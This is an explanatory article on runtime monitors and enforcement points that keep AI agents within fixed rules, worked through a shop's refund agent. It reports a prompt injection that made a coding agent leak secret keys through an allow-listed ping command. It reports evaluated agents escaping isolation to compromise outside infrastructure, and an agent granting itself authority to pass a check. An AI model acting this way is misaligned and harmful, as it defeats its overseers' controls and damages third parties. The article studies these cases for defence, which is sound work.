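# Runtime Verification of AI Agents Against Architectural Invariants

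## Agents, invariants and monitors

Runtime verification is a software engineering method for checking a program while it runs. A second program, the monitor, reads a record of what the first one does and reports whether that behaviour satisfies or violates a stated rule. Early work at NASA, around 2000, focused on spacecraft and avionics software. More recently, researchers and cloud companies have applied the method to AI agents, which are language models that act through other software to do things like send email, move money and edit files. While an audit or test samples an agent's behaviour at one moment, a monitor reads the actions of the live system and can stop an action before it takes effect if its builders have put it in the right place.

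### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns one into an agent by running it in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for Claude developers, describes the steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, a structured block that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the operation, such as a database query, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which may then request another tool. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, usually because it has produced its final answer.

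Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code sits between the model's output and, for example, a payment system, and a developer can put a check in that code. For web search, web page retrieval and code execution, however, Anthropic's own servers can run the operation. The company's own code cannot hold such a call, and the application usually sees it only after it has finished.

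*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by two scientists at Amazon Web Services (AWS), relies on the same fact about the loop. Because the model can act only through the code that invokes its tools, the scientists want the controls at that boundary, outside both the agent and the tools. They grant that checks inside each tool are more robust than instructions to the model, but say these checks become hard to audit once many tools have their own. AWS sells the product the post describes, though the point about the loop does not depend on the product.

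Chris and Rich (2026), in *AI Invariants Part 1*, a post for the security research firm Securosis, argue that the surrounding code is more dependable than the model because it is standard, deterministic software. The model draws each next word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. They are right about this difference, but removing the randomness would not remove the problem. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, a model that runs deterministically can still produce a forbidden action once an attacker changes its input.

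Nobody can state in advance which inputs will lead a model to take a forbidden action. Training a model never to do X makes X less likely, but how much less depends on the inputs and the context, which is why Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, call the resulting guarantee conditional and statistical. They criticise probabilistic checkers for the same reason. If a checker correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

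A programmer can read every branch of a short function that compares an amount with a limit. The function returns the same decision for the same figures, whatever text the model produced beforehand. It may contain a mistake, but it then fails the same way every time, which makes the mistake easier to find.

### Rules that hold whatever the model outputs

An architectural invariant is a rule about a system's components, permissions, data flows or order of actions that must hold in every run, whatever the model outputs. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) gives a basic example: every action with an outside effect must pass through a gateway that checks it against policy, so the model never reaches a tool directly. Chris and Rich also require that nobody write exceptions to an invariant. If a supervisor sometimes needs to exceed a limit, the designers must build that power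 into the rule.

Some invariants concern authority, meaning who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule for a refund tool under which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. (Cedar is AWS's open-source language for permissions. The printed code in fact asks for an amount below 500, so it would turn down a refund of exactly $500. A sentence and its coded version come apart that easily.)

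Other invariants fix the order of actions. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents and needs both an approval and a recent checkpoint (a saved state it can return to) before it applies a repair.

Data-flow invariants limit where information may travel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case that shows why permissions on commands cannot replace them. An instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file. The agent then ran the network command "ping", which sent the keys to an attacker's server inside an address lookup. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ping was on its allow-list. The system needed to enforce a rule that keys do not leave the machine through any command.

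Resource limits cap spending, time or the number of calls. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), two agents share a budget of $100,000. Because they act independently, both can spend at the same moment and together exceed the budget, even if each follows its own rules. Enforcing the cap requires checking the shared total and adding to it in a single step.

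Isolation invariants keep parts of a system from accessing one another. In an example from AWS, an agent handling one customer's session must not look up another customer's data.

"The answer is helpful" is not an invariant. Its truth depends on the customer and on who is judging, and no recorded event settles it. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) counts the quality of reasoning and generation among "model-intrinsic properties", which a better model may improve, and keeps these apart from architectural guarantees, which concern the software that runs the model. The paper also rejects the forecast that sufficiently advanced models will make an outer layer of control unnecessary. The shared budget supports that position, because two models can each reason without a slip from what they see and still overspend together. For rules that exist only to catch bad reasoning the argument seems weaker,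 since a model that never reasoned badly would never trip them. (Nobody has such a model.)

Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that formal policy languages cannot express them. A program can enforce "Never share sensitive data" only after a person has replaced "sensitive" with something the program can test, such as a list of database fields.

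### The refund agent

An online shop runs a customer-service agent with tools for looking up orders, sending email and issuing refunds. The shop wants three invariants to hold:

1. Each refund needs an unused approval for the same order and the same amount.
2. Refunds total at most $500 a day.
3. Customer data never goes to an outside address.

Without the word "unused", a single approval would allow the same refund repeatedly. The daily cap is stricter than AWS's limit on single refunds, which would allow ten $400 refunds, totaling $4,000. Before enforcing the rule on customer data, the shop has to decide which fields count as customer data and which addresses count as its own.

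A checker cannot decide the approval rule or the daily cap from the tool call alone. A request to refund $120 on order 4417 looks the same whether or not a supervisor has approved it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, regard this as the usual situation with agents: a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, or a deletion because no one approved it. They call a policy action-local if the checker can decide it from the current call, and history-dependent if the checker also needs earlier events. They exclude policies about the meaning of free text from this kind of monitoring.

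A runtime checker for the refund agent has four parts: the rule, the record of events, the decision and the intervention. Suppose a customer has returned headphones from order 4417, a supervisor has approved a $120 refund in the shop's approval system, and the agent has already refunded $310 that day.

The rule is the shop's invariants written in a form a program can evaluate, fixed before the agent starts work. The record of events, or trace, lists in order what has happened in the run, including the supervisor's approval with its order number and amount. Because the daily cap spans many conversations, the checker also needs a total that carries over between runs.

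Ferrando requires the record of an approval to come from the approval system itself. A model's statement does not count as evidence, because the model may be repeating a customer's claim that the manager has already agreed. AWS also distinguishes between sources in a sample discount rule, which takes the customer's membership tier from a signed login token that the model cannot manipulate and the order quantity from the model's own tool call.

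The model now outputs the call for $120 on order 4417. The enforcement point, the place in the software where an action waits for a decision, holds the call. The monitor finds a matching approval that no earlier refund has used and adds $120 to the day's total of $310. The new total of $430 is under the cap, so the monitor returns a verdict of no violation. The decision is to allow the call, and the intervention is only to release it to the payment service. The checker then marks the approval as used and records the day's total as $430.

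An hour later the customer writes again to ask where the money is, and the model outputs the identical call. This time the monitor finds no unused approval and reports a violation. The enforcement point blocks the call and returns a refusal to the model instead of a result. The refusal includes the reason, so the agent can tell the customer that the refund is already on its way. Enforcement is deterministic because the same rule, recorded history and pending action always give the same decision. The second call got a different decision because the history had changed.

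The blocked call still belongs in the record, but Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects. For example, if the refund agent's checker added the blocked $120 to the day's total, the total would reach $550 and the checker would refuse every further refund until midnight, including an approved $60 refund for someone else. If the checker counts only completed refunds, the $60 refund brings the total to $490, which is within the cap.

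AgenticRV, Ferrando's system for agents, divides the work in much the same way. Adapters turn activity in an agent framework into events, monitors return verdicts on them, a decision policy selects a reaction, and the adapter carries it out. The policy is a separate component because several monitors may check one action. In the shop, one monitor could track approvals and another could track the daily total, and the policy would determine what happens when only one of them reports a violation.

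### Verification and enforcement

In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define runtime verification as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. They stress that it typically does not change the run. Responding to a violation goes beyond runtime verification in the strict sense. In their example, a web server should give documents only to users who have logged in. A monitor detects a request made before login, and additional code responds with a login screen. Runtime enforcement adds this response to verification, so the checker can stop or change an action before it takes effect.

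A shop with verification alone would learn of a second $120 refund only after the money had gone out. An offline monitor, which reads stored logs, might detect it overnight, while an online monitor, which reads events as they arrive, might detect it within a second. Even an online monitor can't prevent the payment unless something holds the call while the monitor checks it. Mistakes in verification do less harm, though, because a mistaken report takes an employee a few minutes to check, while a mistaken block leaves a customer without a refund.

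With enforcement, an invariant can hold even if the model repeatedly attempts actions that would break it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines security violations to exclude prohibited actions that the system blocks before execution. The shop's agent could repeatedly attempt forbidden refunds without breaching the approval rule, as long as the system blocked each one.

### Where the ideas come from

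Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system. Leucker and Schallhart explain that a monitor checks only the execution it observes, so it cannot establish whether other executions are correct, but it needs no model and works on a black box. Havelund and Rosu, of NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois, presented an early tool in *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* (2002). It checked running Java programs against properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. In 2008 Leucker and Schallhart described an architecture with layers for logging, monitoring, diagnosis and mitigation, a forerunner of the four parts above. They expected the method to suit online services that behave as "autonomous agents acting according to certain contracts",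 because nobody could analyse such systems fully before running them.

They were not writing about language models, but the same reasoning applies. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the language model as an opaque component. No one can verify its reasoning, but a monitor can still check its observable behaviour. In this view, models may help people draft rules or predict what a system will do next, but monitor construction and enforcement must stay formal.

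The practice of enforcing invariants from outside an untrusted component comes from computer security. An operating system checks a program's requests for files and other resources rather than assuming the program is well behaved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model inside an agent the same way. A reference monitor outside the model should permit or reject each action according to an explicit policy, and no action should be able to bypass it, a requirement known as complete mediation. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including the ping case, and traces each to security principles that the product had failed to apply. The argument is plausible but retrospective, and working out which principle would have stopped a known attack is easier than building a system that withstands new attacks.

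The paper addresses the objection that a capable enough agent will find a way out of any confinement. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, used a shared service for software packages to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They also used the service to reach the internet, and then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that mediation was incomplete, because the package service would make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and that the failure is therefore not evidence against containment itself. This explains the incident well enough, but leaves open whether anyone can close every such path in a large, general-purpose service, which the paper concedes is difficult. The shop has a smaller boundary to guard, provided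 that its payment service accepts refunds only through the enforcement point. If the agent could also run arbitrary commands, and a payment password were stored on the same machine, it could issue refunds that the monitor never saw.

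## What an audit shows and what only a check during execution can show

The shop can check its refund agent by analysing the workflow before anything runs, testing the agent before launch, monitoring each live run, or reviewing the logs afterwards. An audit, test or certification assesses the agent at one point in time. Auditors may use static analysis, test results and old logs, but they do not intercept the agent's requests to the payment service during live runs.

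| Moment | What the checker sees | What it can conclude | Can it prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the workflow | The steps, the tools and the permitted routes between them | Whether any route in the design breaks a rule | Yes, if the developer repairs the design before launch |
| Testing before deployment | Complete runs on chosen inputs | An upper limit on the violation rate for similar inputs | Yes, for faults that the tests happen to trigger |
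| Monitoring during execution | The current run up to the pending action | Whether this action breaks a rule, given the history | Yes, if an enforcement point holds the action |
| Review of logs | Whatever the system recorded of finished runs | Whether those runs complied, if the record suffices | Only in later runs |

A run can be hard to judge even when all of it is visible. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 72 checkers, from simple rule scanners to language models acting as judges, on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. Before a run, the task was to spot tools the agent did not need. Flagging every tool scored 0.601 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a rule scanner scored about 0.65, and the best judge scored 0.695. During a run, the task was to predict failure. On tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, no checker reached 0.70 on a measure where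 guessing scores 0.5, even with the whole trace in view. After failed runs from another collection, the best judge in the main group identified the decisive mistake 45% of the time, and newer models did so 45% to 50% of the time.

Most of these tasks involve predicting or explaining failure in general, which is harder than checking whether an exact rule holds. The refund monitor only checks whether the history contains an unused approval for order 4417, so it does not need to forecast how the conversation will end.

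### Paths that nobody has run

A monitor checks only the steps that actually run. Suppose the shop's workflow sends ordinary refunds through a supervisor but sends goodwill refunds for late parcels straight to payment. If no parcel has been late since launch, the fault won't appear in any log. An enforcing monitor would block the first goodwill refund, so no unapproved payment would go out, but the design error would first show up as a customer's blocked refund.

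Static analysis can find the fault before anyone triggers it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads workflows from four common agent frameworks. It turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes are steps (a model call, a tool, a human review, a router that picks a branch) and whose arrows are permitted moves. Ordinary graph searches then find dead ends and unreachable exits. To check approvals, the program removes every human-review node and searches again from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, some route skips human review, and the program prints that route for the developer.

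To check rules about order, the program also turns each rule into a small state machine, for example with one state for "no violation so far" and another for "violated". It then explores the graph and the state machine together, visiting each combination of workflow step and rule state at most once. A workflow of 12 steps and a rule with two states give at most 24 combinations, however many different runs the workflow allows.

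Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with typical faults included on purpose. Five had structural defects and ten had no human-review step, but because the faults were deliberate, these counts are weak evidence of how often real workflows are faulty. The researchers also generated 180 random runs and checked 15 rules against them. For two common kinds of rule, the static check found every violation that the random runs exposed, plus a missing review of a drafted email that the runs happened not to expose. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

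The count of ten also comes from a weaker check than the shop needs. That check tests only whether a human-review node exists anywhere in the workflow, so a review on the wrong branch would pass. Refunds need the route-based check, which still depends on recognising which steps are human. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the program searches for "human" in the step's name, so it would misclassify a step called "supervisor_signoff" as a model call. It may also report routes that the live conditions would never permit, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often. If the software changes its own graph during a run, somebody has to repeat the analysis.

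When an agent is a simple loop in which the model may choose any tool at any turn, the graph contains little to analyse. Static analysis could confirm that every route to the payment service passes through the enforcement point, but not that a supervisor approved $120 for order 4417, because any approval would happen during the run.

### What 300 clean test runs establish

Testing does exercise the model. Suppose the shop puts its agent through 300 independent test conversations and finds no violation. If the true chance of a violation is *p* per run, the chance of *N* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

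*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

For 300 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%. An agent with a higher violation rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies policies trained by trial and error, uses the same formula to show that about 45 clean runs support a bound of 5% at 90% confidence.

At 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 1% means about 100 violations a day. The real number may be zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out 100 a day. Lowering the bound to an average of one violation a day would take about 30,000 clean runs, or three days of the shop's traffic. A single violation in the original 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 160 violations a day.

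An enforcing monitor checks all 10,000 runs, so the shop does not need to estimate from a sample whether the approval rule held. The shop still depends on the monitor being correct and on nothing bypassing it, and testing those two conditions involves some of the same difficulty as judging from a sample.

Testing also gives weaker assurance in practice than the bound implies. The bound assumes independent runs, and 300 conversations generated from 20 scripts are not independent. It also applies only to inputs like those in the test, whereas someone trying to steal refunds looks for inputs that the testers missed.

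The problem gets worse when harm takes several steps and an attacker may try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what an all-zero test record supports in that case, for evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent at each one from a prepared starting state. The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

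Suppose a fraudster must get the agent to mark a delivered parcel as lost and then request a refund, and each step works once in 1,000 attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of completing both steps is about 1 in 10,000 if every failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, but about 1 in 200 if the "lost" mark stays on the order. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a task has four milestones and the agent fails ten tests at each. From these results, the chance of completing the task is at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress (185 with a computer-assisted bound), but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

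Even these figures depend on the untested assumption that the success rates measured from prepared states are also upper limits in deployment, after every possible history. Limits on the average success rate are not enough. Suppose one wording in a hundred fools the agent at both steps and the rest fool it at neither. Testing each step separately would show a 1% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would give 1 in 10,000. But a fraudster who picks a wording at random and uses it for both steps would succeed 1 time in 100.

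### When the tested system is no longer the running one

The 1% bound applies to the agent the shop tested. If the shop moves to a newer model the following week, the 300 runs are evidence about a system it no longer uses. A reworded prompt, an added tool or a wider permission has the same effect, because each can change which calls the agent makes or what those calls can do. Even if the shop changes nothing, the bound can stop applying because live inputs no longer resemble the test inputs, for example when Christmas brings different requests or a new trick spreads among fraudsters.

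The approval rule does not lapse in this way, because the monitor applies it whichever model requests the refund. But the monitor cannot check a new tool that can move money until the shop routes that tool through the enforcement point.

To make the limits of an assessment explicit, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that lists the agent's permitted actions, the test scenarios, the results, a verdict and a date. A digital signature ties it to one version of the code, the model and the "ontology", a formal description of the industry's concepts and regulations. The certificate becomes invalid if any of these changes, and it expires after a set period. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns systems of several agents, likewise calls for new certification after any change to resources, model, prompt or rules.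 A change in what customers write would trigger neither procedure, though the certificate's expiry date limits how long such a change goes unexamined.

These certificate properties are design requirements, and Tuan and Sanyal did not test them. Their experiment concerned the test scenarios. Language models wrote 1,800 scenarios using different background material, and a judge model compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. The best method covered 48.3% of the requirements on average, while the proposed certificate demands 95%. (Its lead over simply giving the model the agent's role and industry was not statistically significant.)

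The verdict rule is also better suited to measuring general quality than to checking invariants. An agent that passes 95% of its scenarios receives "Approved", so it can fail one in 20 and still go live. For the shop, a single unapproved refund in testing proves that the agent will not always follow the approval rule on its own.

Testing before launch can still catch important faults. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it worked on real cases but its output had no effect. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The cause, identified at the test gate, was a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

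Little research has examined how long such evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and classified 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about validity over time. The difference is large, although only one reviewer screened the papers and the counts don't measure the quality of the work.

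The configuration can also be wrong on the day of the assessment. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had reached real systems from misconfigured tests. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the test environment lacked complete network isolation, so any assessment based on the intended design would have judged an environment that did not exist. Safeguards were also disabled, so the models under test differed from those OpenAI's customers used. An auditor can reduce this risk by trying to open a connection from inside the test environment instead of reading its network diagram. However, the result applies only to the network at that moment, and someone may open a new route the next day. A check on every outgoing connection would also cover the new route, provided all traffic has to pass through the check.

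### What logs must support

A review of logs comes too late for the run in question, but it can settle a dispute about it and reveal a pattern across thousands of runs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from an agent that emails customer information to someone who should not have received it. The recipient complains the next day. They set out five conditions that the records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

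- The auditor can recover the action, including its arguments and result.
- The record covers the surrounding events, such as retries and approvals.
- It contains enough to decide whether the action complied with the rule.
- It links the action to whoever or whatever was responsible.
- It has protection against later alteration.

The surrounding events matter because the same final action can have different histories. An email may have gone out normally, or the agent may have been blocked and then rewritten it until a version passed. A log of only successful actions would look the same in both cases.

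Nian and colleagues let an audit conclude that a run complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if it depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains. Suppose the shop records each refund's order number but not its amount. An auditor then can't tell from the log whether the amounts matched the approvals, and more entries of the same kind or further analysis wouldn't help.

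The paper supports its case with three separate studies. A static scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This evidence is indirect, because a project can have insecure tools and still keep good logs. However, an attacker who controls a tool may also be able to falsify what it reports.

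The second study used Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls, checks them against policy and signs a record of each decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Even if the attacks were a random sample, the formula above would give an upper bound of about 6% on the share that gets through. But the attacks were selected, and real attackers can adapt, so the result is better evidence that recording decisions as they happen adds little delay than that Aegis stops attacks in general.

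The third study examines what an auditor can do when the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, which lets an auditor with the key later identify which agent wrote which part. When the researchers removed all the agents' identities, the method attributed between 21% and 25% of the text correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. This is some help in a dispute, but the method recovers only authorship, so it cannot establish whether a supervisor approved a refund.

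Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, as they acknowledge, and have not fully audited any single deployed system. But their claim about missing fields does not depend on those experiments. It also applies to live monitors, because a monitor that never receives the refund amount cannot check it.

### Judging the rules and the monitor

A monitor applies the rule it is given, even if that rule is wrong. One sample rule in *Agentproof* is named "Deploy approval", but its formula requires an approval after a deployment and before the next one. An agent that deploys new software first and gets approval afterwards satisfies the rule. A monitor would find no violation in any such run, but a person could find the error by comparing the formula with the company's policy.

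Rules can also be correct but incomplete. The shop's three invariants let a customer keep the headphones and still receive $120 if a supervisor approved the refund, because none of them requires the warehouse to confirm the return. An auditor who asks how the shop loses money might propose that rule, but monitoring against the existing three would never reveal the need for it.

An auditor also needs to examine the monitor. The auditor can submit a refund without an approval, see what happens to payments when the monitor is switched off, and search for credentials that would let the agent pay without going through the monitor. Later changes to the agent and its tools could still make the monitor unfit for use.

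### Periodic and continuing duties in law

The European Union's AI Act sets continuing duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them during use and interrupt them if necessary. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

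None of these duties applies yet. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, gives the same dates. The provisions that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover AI-generated intimate and child abuse material and the marking of generated content, not the logging of agents' actions.

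The Act also requires a conformity assessment at particular moments: before a high-risk system goes on the market and again after a substantial modification. According to The Legal 500, systems already in use when the new dates arrive generally come under the high-risk requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Some changes are therefore legal grounds for another review, but a shift in customers' behaviour is not a change of design.

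Articles 12 and 14 do not require a monitor that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. A company could keep logs and give an employee a stop button, and still learn of a forbidden payment only after the money had gone. The Act also does not list the fields that most systems must log, so a company's logs could lack the information needed to tell whether its own rules were broken.

The shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk areas. But since 2 August 2026, if it serves customers in the EU, it has been required to make clear to them that they are dealing with an AI system.

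Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day would handle 3.65 million between one audit and the next.

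## Writing an invariant that a monitor can decide

The shop's approval rule, in English, is that each refund needs an unused approval for the same order and amount. A monitor needs a formal version of the rule that is either true or false for any trace it receives. A developer can start with a condition on one call and add to it until the formal rule matches what the shop meant.

### From a single call to a dated approval

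The first version needs no memory:

```
refund(o, a) → a ≤ 500
```

The letter *o* stands for the order and *a* for the amount, and the arrow means "only if". This version excludes a $5,000 refund but does not distinguish an approved $80 refund from an unapproved one. Adding an "approved" field to the call would not help, because the model would fill it in, and its output is not evidence of approval.

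Past-time temporal logic adds operators that look back along the trace. ONCE means "now or at some earlier point", and ALWAYS means "at every point". (Textbooks write them as ◆ and □.)

```
ALWAYS (refund → ONCE approve)
```

The monitor now needs one bit of memory, which it switches on at the first approval and never switches off. A supervisor who approves $10 for a cable therefore also permits every later refund. The generic rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed against recorded agent runs have a similar gap, because they require an approval from the same run as the risky action but not for the same object.

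First-order logic closes that gap with variables that range over the data in the events:

```
ALWAYS, for all o and a:
  refund(o, a) → ONCE approve(o, a)
```

An approval of $80 on order 17 now permits only $80 refunds on order 17, and the monitor stores a list of approved pairs instead of a bit. But it still permits any number of those refunds. To express "unused", the developer needs the operator SINCE:

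```
ALWAYS, for all o and a:
  refund(o, a) → PREVIOUSLY (NOT refund(o, a) SINCE approve(o, a))
```

PREVIOUSLY moves the check to the event just before the refund. By then, an approval for this order and amount must have occurred, with no matching refund after it.

The last addition is a time limit, so that an approval from March cannot release a payment in June:

```
ALWAYS, for all o and a:
  refund(o, a) → ONCE[24h] approve(o, a)
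                 AND PREVIOUSLY (NOT refund(o, a) SINCE approve(o, a))
```

The shop's English rule does not mention the 24 hours, so whoever writes the formula must decide how long an approval lasts. Logicians call the resulting language metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), where "metric" refers to measured time. It requires a timestamp on every event, but the 24-hour limit lets the monitor delete approvals after a day, so the list does not keep growing.

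The formula still has gaps. If order 17 contains two $80 headsets and a supervisor approves both refunds before either goes out, the formula permits only one. It would permit both if each approval had its own number and each refund had to include one.

The rule also does not specify who may approve. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent had access to the tools that grant authority, so it could satisfy the rule by authorising itself to release a patient's record. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each authority and ignoring any that came from the agent.

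The monitoring program limits which of these rules a developer can use. On the evacuation traces, MonPoly, which evaluates MFOTL, flagged six violations of the timed rules, the same six as the researchers' own monitor. DejaVu, which cannot express time limits in its basic form, flagged five. It missed a flight that had every clearance but left too late for an urgent casualty. DejaVu also compares data only for equality, so it could match a refund to an approval for exactly $80 but could not check that a refund is at most $80.

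### The final rule on three events

The monitor does not have to reread the trace at each event. For the final rule it keeps a list of unused approvals with their times. An approval adds an entry. When a refund arrives, the monitor looks for a matching entry no more than 24 hours old and removes it. Suppose a supervisor approves $80 on order 17 and the agent then refunds it twice:

| Event | Stored before | What the monitor finds | Result | Stored after |
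|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 approve(17, $80) | Nothing | No refund to check | No violation | (17, $80), 10:00 |
| 10:05 refund(17, $80) | (17, $80), 10:00 | A match, five minutes old | No violation | Nothing |
| 11:05 refund(17, $80) | Nothing | No match | Violation | Nothing |

At 11:05, an approval for the right order and amount exists in the recent past, so the version with ONCE alone would accept the second refund. The final rule rejects it because the refund at 10:05 came after the only approval and used it up.

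When the monitor also controls payment, the timing of the removal matters. If it removes the entry only after the money has gone out, two refund calls that arrive together can both find a match. If it removes the entry as soon as it releases the call and the payment then fails, the customer loses a valid approval. The monitor can instead reserve the entry while the payment is in progress and restore it if the payment fails.

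### Safety, liveness and the undecided verdict

A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that already makes the violation certain. The approval rule is a safety property because nothing the agent does after an unapproved refund can make the run comply. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as "the customer eventually gets the refund". Formally, every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

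A monitor reads only the beginning of a run, so it needs three verdicts. An invariant is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, *violated* if no continuation does, and *undecided* if some do and others don't.

A single unapproved refund violates the rule "The agent never issues an unapproved refund", but a monitor can't confirm that the rule holds while the agent can still act. It can confirm "The customer eventually gets the refund" once the payment is made. Until then it can't report a violation, because the payment may be the next event, so even after a month without payment the verdict is still "undecided".

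A deadline turns the promise into a safety property. If the rule is "the customer gets the refund within five days of approval", the monitor can report a violation as soon as five days pass without a refund. It needs a clock signal because a missing payment produces no event to trigger a check.

Treating the trace as complete when the run ends also removes the undecided verdict. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan's compliance this way, since a plan is a finite sequence of actions. For the shop, a refund still unpaid when the conversation closes would then count as a violation, even if the payment service pays it the next morning, so a deadline seems better here.

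The undecided verdict does not paralyse the refund monitor. The whole rule remains undecided all day, but the question it poses about each refund concerns only the past, so the monitor can always answer it at once. (Whether an enforcement point can uphold a given rule is a separate matter.)

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

A developer can also write rules in a form closer to ordinary programming. In the language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for agents, each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions to check, and a response. The refund rule might look like this:

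```
rule @refund_approval
trigger Refund
check !has_unused_approval
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The conditions describe the violation, so the rule fires when all of them are true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model examine its own plan. A rule can also fire when the agent's surroundings change or when the agent finishes its task.

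AgentSpec has no ONCE or SINCE, so the conditions worked out in the previous pages would all go into `has_unused_approval`, a Python function that the developer writes separately. This is flexible, and a careful programmer could implement the three-event table in it. But a reviewer who reads only the five lines above can't tell whether an approval expires or covers two refunds.

Wang and colleagues evaluated AgentSpec in three domains, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model:

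| Domain | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 risky requests | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Caught 87.26% of the risky code |
| Household robot | 250 risky tasks and safe counterparts | No hazardous task completed; completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Driving | 8 scenarios of law-breaking | Complied in all 8 | Complied in 5 of 8 |

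The 333 flagged programs are 79% of the total, while the paper claims over 90%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the request asked for. Without those categories, the share is 333 of 364, or 91%. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in the side-channel category, where a program leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its timing. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because those programs were harmless. About one warning in six would therefore have interrupted a user unnecessarily, even on requests chosen to be risky.

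The household results are stronger. Without rules, the robot completed over half of the hazardous tasks in some categories, such as breaking things (78.57%) and damaging property (68.75%). With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a permitted list, covered 96 risky scenarios. For driving, the researchers took their rules from an earlier study of the same scenarios, so full compliance there is little evidence that the rules would work in new situations.

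Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, so most of the effort for a rule in this form goes into writing it. In all three domains the rule writers knew the kinds of danger in advance, whereas the shop would have to identify its own.

### Datalog for chains of authority

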